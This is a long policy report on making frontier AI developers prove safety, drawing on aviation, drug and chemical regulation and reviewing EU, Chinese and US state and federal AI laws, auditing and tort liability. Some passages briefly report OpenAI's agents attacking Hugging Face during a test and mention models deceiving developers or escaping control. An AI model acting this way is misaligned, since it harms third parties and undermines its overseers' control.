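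The employees who checked Boeing's work for the FAA still depended on Boeing for their pay and careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, which cost Boeing about $20 billion, far more than a second sensor and a better review would have cost. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems. It also told the FAA to review a company's assumptions about such systems before delegating decisions on them.

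*Certified Safe* praises the FAA's process, citing only two deaths in US commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. The figure excludes the 737 MAX victims, who were on foreign airlines, and predates the January 2025 collision over Washington that killed 67 people. Flying in the United States remains extremely safe, but pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation deserve some of the credit.

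The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft, which had flown since 1969. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the safety case between 2001 and 2004 in consultation with the defence company QinetiQ, according to *DesCert* (2022), a research report on designing systems for certification. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died.

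Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded that fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The danger had existed for decades, since engineers added equipment for refuelling in flight. BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards in its safety case unresolved, QinetiQ had endorsed the work anyway, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it. All three assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe, so the case became a paperwork exercise. Haddon-Cave found that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. *DesCert* adds that the document distracted people from the very simple requirement to keep fuel away from anything outside the engines that could ignite it.

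Clymer and colleagues cite Haddon-Cave's review when they propose risk cases for AI. Feakins and colleagues point out that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not to accompany them.

### When a demand for evidence worked

BAE and Boeing both had the burden of proving safety, and people still died because nobody with enough independence and knowledge tested their claims. That burden seems to have protected the public best when the developer had to show safety for a defined use, a reviewer could measure failure and understood the product well enough to dispute the evidence, and someone could refuse permission if the evidence was poor.

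| Regime | Defined use | Measurable failure | Reviewer | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs since 1962 | Yes, a disease and a dose | Yes, in trials | FDA specialists | The FDA, before sale |
| US chemicals, 1976–2016 | Rarely | Only where somebody had done tests | The EPA, often without data | The EPA, after proving an unreasonable risk |
| EU chemicals since 2007 | Partly, since companies list the uses | Yes, for many toxic effects | An EU agency that checks a minority of files in depth | Strong if data are missing, weaker once a chemical is registered |
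| British offshore oil since 1992 | Yes, one installation | Yes, for leaks and injuries | The Health and Safety Executive | The Executive, before operation |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Yes | Yes | Largely Boeing's own employees | The FAA, which had incomplete information |
| Nimrod | Yes | Yes | QinetiQ and the Ministry of Defence | The Ministry, which also needed the aircraft |

Thalidomide was kept off the US market because Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, both knew enough to doubt the manufacturer's evidence and had the legal power to act on her doubts. Under the same law, a less persistent reviewer would probably have let the drug go on sale.

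These conditions come from a handful of cases, and it is easy to find a pattern in hindsight. A condition can also be only partly met. For example, a drug's use is only partly defined, because a US doctor can legally prescribe an approved drug for a disease the company never tested it on.

### Does the comparison hold for AI?

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, thinks AI companies should have to persuade a regulator that their systems are safe, much as drug companies do. He says getting a new drug past the FDA takes about a billion dollars' worth of work, and that this seems "the very least we should have for AI" (Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’*). He also told The Guardian that thalidomide had shown that letting a company sell a product first and suing it later is the wrong order (reported in Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*).

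*Certified Safe* makes the case in more detail. It uses the FAA as its template and argues that AI development already has clear stages at which a regulator could intervene. A developer would need permission before starting a very large training run. During training, it would agree with the regulator on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. It could release the model only after passing, and only under stated conditions. Few companies can afford to train such models, so the regulator would have few cases to review. Starting oversight before training would also help protect the model from theft and cover its use inside the company. But *Certified Safe* concedes that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements or reliable experiments for all of them.

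Alan Al-Qareh, a writer and analyst on AI, rejects the comparison with drugs. He told Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل هي فكرة قابلة للتطبيق؟* that a drug takes ten years to get from the laboratory to the patient, while an AI model is out of date within six months. A model that waited years for a licence would be obsolete by the time it was approved. He also expects that only the richest companies could afford a billion-dollar approval process, and prefers compulsory insurance and liability.

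His worry about start-ups is weaker if the rule covers only the largest training runs, as *Certified Safe* proposes. Speed is a more serious objection. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later. The FDA takes six to ten months to review a drug after its trials end. At its current pace, OpenAI would have two to four newer versions by the end of a review that long.

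Other industries have ways to handle updates. A company selling a generic drug shows that the same amount of the active ingredient reaches the bloodstream over the same time as with the original, instead of repeating the original trials. This works because scientists know which measurement shows that two pills are equivalent. Nobody knows of a measurement that would show that a new version of an AI model is as safe as the last one. The 737 MAX shows the risk of such shortcuts. The FAA approved it as an amendment to a design it had first certified in the 1960s, and the fatal flaw was in one of the changes.

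A general-purpose model also has no single use for which a developer could prove it safe. The FDA already faces this problem because companies now build medical devices on such models. In an August 2026 discussion paper, its device centre accepted that testing every possible input is impractical, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The centre suggests assessing these devices more like the way hospitals assess clinicians. A device would first take a broad test of its medical knowledge, communication and safety, and the company would then confirm its performance in real or realistic conditions.

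This is a promising answer to the problem of open-ended use, since society already licenses doctors without testing them on every patient. But examiners know from experience what else a person who passes a medical exam can usually do, whereas a model may answer the hardest questions and then make a mistake no student would. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, thinks the existing regulatory categories do not fit AI even in medicine. He wants Congress to write separate rules for AI models that academic hospitals build for their own use, rather than treat them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

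Deliberate attacks are even harder to fit into the comparison. In 1982 seven people in Chicago died after someone put cyanide in capsules of Tylenol, a common painkiller. Drug trials and reviews cannot predict what a poisoner will do, and the FDA responded by requiring packaging that shows signs of tampering. AI developers face deliberate attackers all the time. Feakins and colleagues, who want AI developers to learn from older industries, acknowledge that engineers have traditionally treated safety and security as separate fields. Aviation's impressive safety record is therefore little evidence of whether the same methods would stop a criminal who adapts to them.

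Nuclear power comes closest to having a numerical standard for rare disasters. According to *Affirmative safety* (2024), reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. The paper argues that AI developers should have to keep risks below limits set by a regulator, and gives one in 100,000 as an example for AI-enabled biological weapons. A nuclear engineer can build up an estimate from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. An AI developer has no comparable parts with known failure rates, so it would be very hard to check whether a system met a limit of one in 100,000. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) predicts that the nuclear industry's demand for certainty will strain traditional safety cases even for AI that does a specific job in a plant.

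Governments could supply the other two conditions, a competent reviewer and the power to refuse, without any scientific advance. The FDA's drug centre had more than 2,200 employees by 2006, and company fees paid for part of its growth. Fees could also let the small US centre for testing AI models grow, and developers that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model could easily pay them. The law would have to set the fees, and companies could not be allowed to choose their reviewer.

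Chemicals may be a better guide to AI than drugs or aircraft. Like an AI model, a chemical can have thousands of uses, many of them discovered after it goes on sale, and no single test can establish that all of them are safe. The EU required companies to supply specified data before selling a chemical, rather than proof that every use was safe, and left public authorities to decide what risk was acceptable. Today's tests would allow a similar rule for AI, but Europe's incomplete files suggest that it would need inspectors to check what companies submit.

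## What do current laws and bills require, and who checks?

The table covers the main rules and proposals for frontier models as of early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act entry is based on the text introduced in July.

| Rule | Status | What the developer must show | To whom | When | Who checks | If the developer fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | In force | That it has tested the model and reduced serious risks | The EU's AI Office | Before release and after | The developer, usually with outside evaluators; the AI Office can run its own tests | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; orders to restrict or withdraw the model |
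| California SB 53 | In force | A published safety framework, and that it follows it | The public and the state's emergency office | By release, then after incidents | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, applies from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | The public and a new state office | By release, then after incidents | The state | State penalties |
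| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, audits from 2028 | Much the same, plus an audit | The public, the state and the auditor | Yearly, for the audit | An independent auditor | State penalties |
| China's generative AI rules | In force | That answers meet content and security rules | The Cyberspace Administration | Before public launch | The company tests, officials review | No public launch |
| US order of 2 June 2026 | Voluntary | Nothing; it may offer access | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before wider access | Federal testers | No penalty |
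| White House accord | Voluntary | That it has internal controls | A board committee and an auditor | Not tied to a release | An external auditor | No legal penalty |
| FRONTIER Act | Before House committees | That it follows its framework; the largest developers must also show adequate safeguards | The Commerce Department and the public | At release, then at least yearly | Auditors and licensed verifiers | Up to $1 million a day per violation; emergency orders |
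| American AI Security Act | Introduced in November | The model, its training and its test results | The National Security Agency (NSA) | Before release | The NSA | No release, unless the government is late |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July | That it can shut the system down | The Homeland Security Department | Mostly after release | The department | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order |
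| Anthropic's draft bill | Not introduced | Test results and published safety plans | The Commerce Department and the public | Before release and after | Registered evaluators | A judge may block the model |

### Safety, or a company's own plan?

An outside checker can assess whether a model is safe, or only whether its developer did what it promised. Suppose a developer's framework promises not to release a coding model until its filter blocks 90% of trial attacks, and the filter blocks 92%. An auditor who checks the promise will find that the developer kept it, but an evaluator who checks safety may object that 8% of attacks still get past the filter, which is far too many when an attacker can try thousands of times.

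The laws in California, New York and Illinois test whether a company followed its own plan. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit would do the same, but the government would set minimum requirements for the plan. The White House accord concerns internal controls, so its auditors will probably also check whether companies follow their own procedures.

The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers, the NSA's reviewers and the evaluators in Anthropic's draft would examine whether AI systems are safe. The EU's AI Office can already do so. Under the June order, federal testers can too, but only if the developer agrees to take part. Chinese reviewers look mainly at what a chatbot tells the public. The AI Kill Switch Act would test only whether a company can turn its system off.

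### Europe's report before release

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. The Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice. A developer that does not sign the code must show in some other way that it meets these requirements.

Under the code's safety chapter, a developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept, then tests the model and goes ahead only if the risk is within that limit. It normally sends the AI Office a report explaining its reasoning before release. This is closer to a safety case than anything in American law, but the developer does not have to wait for approval. The Commission can demand documents, test the model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

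The code normally requires outside evaluators. According to CSIS, developers may do without them if their model is similar to one already considered safe or if they cannot find suitable experts. Companies complained that requiring outside evaluators went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The exception for similar models makes sense for a minor update, but small gains can add up, as with Anthropic's comparisons between its own models.

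The EU also covers more models than the American states do. Its strictest duties start at 10^25 training operations, compared with the usual American threshold of 10^26, and its AI Office can designate a smaller model that poses a comparable risk. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 and around 15 between the two thresholds, according to CSIS. Both counts are probably too low, since outsiders often cannot estimate how much computation a new model used.

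European developers must consider large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as well as weapons and cyberattacks. The code gives them two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

### From SB 1047 to the Illinois audits

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have placed duties on AI developers, the companies that rent computing power to them, and auditors. Developers would have needed a way to shut down a model completely. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, along with some expensive modified versions.

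Newsom objected that a law limited to the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because a small specialised model might be just as dangerous. That is a good argument for a broader law, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the 10^26 threshold and limited its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An early version would have required the attorney general to propose legislation if smaller developers posed a catastrophic risk, but legislators removed this. SB 53's lighter duties, and the weaker industry opposition that came with them, explain its success better than Newsom's stated concern about scope.

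Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. It must also publish a report on each new model by the time of release, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, less than an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

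In *Trust but Verify*, published a year after SB 53 passed, Scott Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that California still needs to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. Part of the problem is the law's definition of an incident, which, as enacted, counts a loss of control only if the model causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, so that part of the definition would not have covered the attack. A separate part covers models that deceive their developer, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

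New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Legislators removed its whistleblower protections before the governor signed it.

Legislators also removed compulsory outside evaluation from both bills. CSIS reports that the first version of RAISE included this requirement but that it met fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and took it out before the final vote. Both laws now require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, so a developer that used none can comply by reporting that.

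Illinois kept the audits in its law. Anthropic and OpenAI took part in the negotiations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). OpenAI's Chris Lehane calls the strategy "reverse federalism," in which states pass similar laws that become a national standard before Congress acts. Industry support made the Illinois law easier to pass. It may also explain why the state's auditors will check compliance but cannot block a model.

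California has since passed two laws on auditors. AB 1405 began as a proposal for a public register of AI auditors, with rules against conflicts of interest. SB 813 began as a proposal for state-approved private bodies to certify AI models.

### China's test questions

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion to complete a security assessment and file the service with the authorities before launch.

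A 2024 technical standard describes how to test such a service. The company compiles at least 2,000 questions covering risks such as forbidden political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. It must also answer nearly all the questions it should answer, so a company cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

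Hundreds of services have completed this process, so a government can run a pre-release check on a large scale. But officials can recognise a forbidden answer much more easily than predict a catastrophe. A 5% failure rate would also be far too high for requests to help build a biological weapon. The rules also serve political censorship and do not cover models that a company uses only internally.

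### Two sets of promises in Washington

In spring 2026 Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said White House officials were studying an order under which models with significant security implications would be released to the public only "after they've been proven safe". Officials became concerned about such models after reports that Anthropic's Mythos could find thousands of software flaws on its own.

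The order that Trump signed on 2 June asks agencies to set up a system in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk reports that the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licences, preclearance or permits. The federal testing centre also has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. These agreements can give officials valuable information, but they do not shift the burden of proof to the companies.

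On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force, so the companies can drop their auditors without breaking any law. If they hire the auditors by the end of December, as promised, those auditors will start a year before the first ones in Illinois.

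### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), Obernolte and Trahan's bill, is the most detailed federal proposal. It applies to developers that have started training a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it has two higher tiers. A developer is "large" if, over three years, it has revenue above $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI development. It is "very large" if its revenue exceeds $5 billion and its spending reaches $10 billion. A laboratory that spent $20 billion but had almost no revenue would fall outside both upper tiers, however capable its models were.

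A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the law to dangerous models trained with less computation.

The bill would require all frontier developers to publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. They would also have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. Unlike SB 53, the bill counts any loss of control as an incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. The deadline would have made little difference in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI announced its role within about a day of finding the evidence. It might have mattered for the incident involving Australia's Medicare portal, which OpenAI took at least ten days to report, but the bill would have required the company to tell the US government, not the Australian government.

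Large developers would also publish safety frameworks and hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed them. Very large developers would need a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. Its review would cover models used internally as well as those on the market.

To get a licence, a verifier would submit its testing methods, its plan for updating them, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary would have to find that the methods were adequate and that the verifier was independent of the AI industry. The verifier would then report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it was responding to any recommended corrections, and the verifier would have another seven days to say whether it considered the response adequate. If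 new information undermined an earlier conclusion, the verifier would have seven days to report it.

The bill defines safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $50 billion a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the model passes. A model with the same risk but only $5 billion a year in benefits fails. This is a coherent economic standard, but it allows a more useful product to be more dangerous. A nuclear regulator doesn't accept a greater chance of a meltdown just because a reactor sells more electricity. The standard also gives developers an incentive to overestimate their models' benefits.

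As introduced, the bill does little when a developer rejects a verifier's advice. A company could face a penalty for refusing access or missing a report, but the bill sets no specific penalty for declining a recommended correction. The government could intervene only if the risk became imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes licensed verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies close safety gaps earlier.

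Trahan's revision of 19 November would address this by letting officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. It would also expand independent verification and create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. At the end of November she had published only a summary, so it was still unclear what standard such an order would have to meet and what right companies would have to contest it.

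### Who pays the auditor?

The FRONTIER Act would let a developer choose and pay its yearly auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the payment could not depend on the result. These rules would prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but a developer could still hire a more agreeable auditor the following year.

Licensed verifiers would face the same pressure, because they would have few possible clients. Suppose a verifier earns $20 million a year from one developer and thinks a harsh report would carry a 50% chance of losing that client. The report would then cost the verifier $10 million on average. If its licence is worth $200 million, the verifier would be better off financially being lenient unless leniency carried more than a 5% chance of losing the licence.

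The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if the verifier had missed serious weaknesses or its methods had become obsolete. But a catastrophe might be so rare that a lenient verifier could work for decades without being caught. The bill therefore allows the government to order extra assessments that reproduce earlier findings. If officials ordered repeats of one assessment in five and always caught leniency, the verifier in the example would expect to lose $40 million by being lenient. The department would need many more expert staff for this than a testing centre with a $10 million budget can employ.

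The bill would also make verifiers immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes another reason for them to be strict. But without some protection, few firms might agree to certify a model that could cause a trillion dollars in damage.

Fathom argues that competition between verifiers would improve testing methods faster than a government could by writing one method into law. That is plausible if the government can tell good verifiers from bad ones. Otherwise, verifiers will compete to please the developers who pay them. Anthropic's draft is more exposed to this problem because evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves, without a licence or official standards. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the legal researcher Charlie Bullock's prediction that evaluators would compete to offer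 "the least bothersome audits available".

A government could avoid much of this conflict by charging developers a fee and assigning the auditors itself. This would cost companies no more, but it would require a larger public agency. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told a Washington panel on 1 December that his colleagues were trying to prevent conflicts of interest without expanding government. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), replied that lawmakers must first decide what an audit would measure. He is right that an auditor without a standard can offer little more than an opinion, but lawmakers could easily write a standard that covers only paperwork, and it would be of little use.

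Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors and verifiers would have access to all the records, staff and systems they reasonably needed, including unredacted documents. A developer could require the yearly auditor to work on its premises and could restrict note-taking and copying. Its security rules for verifiers would have to be narrowly tailored, and verifiers would have to disclose any significant limits on their access.

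This would be a great improvement on METR's position at Anthropic. The public could still receive a heavily redacted assessment, but the Under Secretary and the US attorney general could read the full version and its supporting material. The Under Secretary could also review whether the redactions were justified. The rules for the yearly audit are less clear. One clause lets officials request a redacted report, while another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they redact.

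### Who could stop a model?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, internal use or release if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The Secretary would have to state the reasons for the order and what the company must do to get it lifted. The company could ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day per violation.

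These rules would fix much of what was wrong with the June letter to Anthropic, which gave no details of the security concern. They would also be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but an official might still try to justify an order on other grounds.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would intervene earlier, by requiring developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it or deploying a substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for dangerous capabilities involving cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release.

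Gottheimer argues that private testers cannot replace this review because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. The NSA knows more about cyberattacks than most auditors. But the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline, so the review would protect the public only if Congress gave the agency enough staff to meet that deadline. The review would also come too late to prevent accidents during training.

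The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned an operator offering them to others at least $500 million in the previous year. If "system" means a particular model, a new model would be exempt until it had a year of sales, and its developer might have replaced it by then.

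The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which began in such a test with a model OpenAI had not released. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in that attack.

Anthropic's draft would give a judge the final decision on whether to block a model. Baker Botts explains that only the Commerce Department could ask for a block, in a federal court in Washington, D.C. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

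Critics say this would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the outside evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would cause. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not also require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. This may matter less than he suggests, because the government would already have to prove the danger to win its case. He has a stronger objection to the draft's limits on state courts and legislatures, which could no longer suspend a model because of a catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could not set safety standards either, so any stricter rule would need another act of Congress.

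Anthropic told Bloomberg that its proposal would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments" and would require testing, publication and independent review (The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*). After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. Hashim also says the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

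The company received an order with 90 minutes' notice and little explanation, so it has good reason to want a judge who can protect developers from arbitrary officials. But the department would have to win its case before it could act, so the model would stay on the market if nobody knew whether the safeguards would hold. The power to halt development that Amodei requested on 30 November appears to go further than his company's October draft.

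Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, the government would also bear the burden of proof, although an emergency order would take effect before the hearing. The American AI Security Act would place more of the burden on developers, but only until the review period ended.

### A federal floor or a ceiling?

Congress can preempt, or override, state law in two ways. It can set a ceiling, which bars states from requiring more than federal law does, or a floor, which overrides weaker state rules but allows stricter ones.

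The June draft of the federal package would have overridden a California law on disclosing training data as well as the state safety laws, according to Roll Call (2026). The July version of the FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from placing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply general laws such as negligence.

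This version of the federal bill would keep most of the substance of existing state safety laws. Its deadline for reporting incidents is as short as New York's and much shorter than California's usual 15 days, and it requires a yearly compliance audit, as Illinois does. But states could no longer respond when they found a new problem. Developers would have a year to publish frameworks and hire auditors, and very large ones would have a year from the first licence to hire a verifier. If preemption took effect as soon as the bill became law, the state rules could lapse long before their federal replacements applied.

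The technology industry wants one national standard because it fears companies will face different definitions and conflicting duties from state to state. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure rests on the group's own assumptions about AI adoption and productivity.

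Schruers pointed out on 1 December that some states require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. This conflict is real, but it concerns online safety. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois are similar enough that a developer could probably comply with all three by following the strictest requirement on each point. The case for a ceiling is therefore weaker for frontier safety than for AI law as a whole.

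Fiefia accepts a federal role in catastrophic risks that cross state lines but opposes broad preemption. He criticised the three-year freeze in the June draft, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". The official summary of the July bill mentions no expiry date, so his objection applies at least as strongly to that bill.

Trahan's November revision would make federal rules a minimum that states could exceed, instead of a maximum. Courts would then have to decide which law is more protective, which can be difficult. Suppose a state required developers to report incidents within 24 hours, a stricter deadline than the federal one, but defined incidents more narrowly, so its law covered fewer events. Congress could avoid some of these disputes by having courts compare the laws one duty at a time, though companies would then have to follow a mixture of state and federal rules.

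The Trump administration has also tried to discourage state laws without waiting for Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department team to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president cannot abolish state laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). He is right that an order alone cannot do so, but political pressure can work without legal force. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that Fiefia's frontier AI bill was "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate after clearing a House committee without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

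### What the new Congress changes

According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats from 3 January 2027. They will choose the committee leaders and decide which bills reach a vote, so any House bill is more likely to set a federal floor than a ceiling. Lieu, who will hold the party's fourth-ranking House post, is drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure. He says he would reject any bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. He also wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the current session ends.

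Several proposals go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Democratic Representative Pramila Jayapal would require AI companies to get federal charters, and those worth $1 billion or more would need congressional approval. High-risk systems would undergo tests in isolated government facilities before release. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and has won a House seat, wants independently verified safety standards with fines for violations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

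None of these bills can become law with Democratic votes alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 more votes in the House to override him. Bipartisan sponsors therefore matter, but Obernolte has not yet agreed to Trahan's changes.

At the December panel, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, and Schruers expected only some movement. States may act sooner. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and Fiefia, who has won a seat in Utah's Senate, plans to reintroduce his bill there.

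## Can liability replace evidence before release?

Even if Congress passes none of these bills, people harmed by an AI system can sue its developer under existing law. Some scholars think that lawsuits, with a few changes to the rules, could achieve most of what regulation is meant to achieve. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) argues that liability directly addresses the central problem that frontier developers create risks for other people. He was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who saw tort law, the law on compensating people for wrongful harm, mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulators have proper rules.

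If Weil is right, regulators could avoid much of the difficulty of deciding what counts as evidence of safety. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to look for dangers and choose the cheapest precautions, without anyone telling it which tests to run.

### What a victim has to prove

Suppose criminals use M, the coding model from the earlier safety case, to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies as a result. Her family could try three kinds of claim against M's developer.

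In a negligence claim, the family must show that the developer owed the patient a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused her death. Courts often look at what other companies do, but common practice is not a complete defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat that had no working radio. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found a breach of duty, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, a developer could not excuse a weak filter by pointing out that its competitors' filters were just as weak.

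A product liability claim depends on a defect in the product's manufacture, design or warnings. For a design defect, many American courts expect the victim to describe a safer design that the company could reasonably have used.

Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, the developer would have to pay for the harm however careful it had been. Courts apply this rule to activities such as blasting and keeping wild animals, and Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that they should also apply it to frontier AI development. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* points out that state legislatures could also require courts to do so for certain kinds of harm.

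The family may struggle to prove a defect. M can answer the same request differently on different days, so one dangerous answer does not establish one. The family would need to know how often the filter failed and which alternatives the developer rejected, but the developer holds that information. The developer may also have replaced the version that the criminals used. MoFo Tech's *AI Trends for 2026* notes that product liability law assumes fairly static products and does not easily fit systems that change after release.

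Causation is even harder to prove. A civil court normally asks whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose such attacks succeed 6% of the time without M and 10% of the time with it. M then accounts for four of every ten successful attacks, but nobody can tell which four. On those figures alone, there is only a 40% chance that M caused any given victim's harm, so all ten victims lose and the developer pays nothing.

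The statistics would support the victims' case only if M more than doubled the success rate. The 2025 biology trial's pooled estimate was 1.42, which would mean that AI accounted for only about 30% of the successes. A log showing that M wrote the code used in the attack would be much better evidence than an average, but the developer holds the logs too.

The developer will also argue that the criminals, not M, caused the death. Courts are less willing to accept this argument if the company should have foreseen the crime, and a developer that has rated its own model "Critical" for cyberattacks would struggle to argue that an attack was unforeseeable. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate, and they want AI companies to have a similar responsibility for misuse.

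### The chatbot suits

Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide avoid part of the problem with third parties, because the person who died was the user. Long written records also show what the chatbot said.

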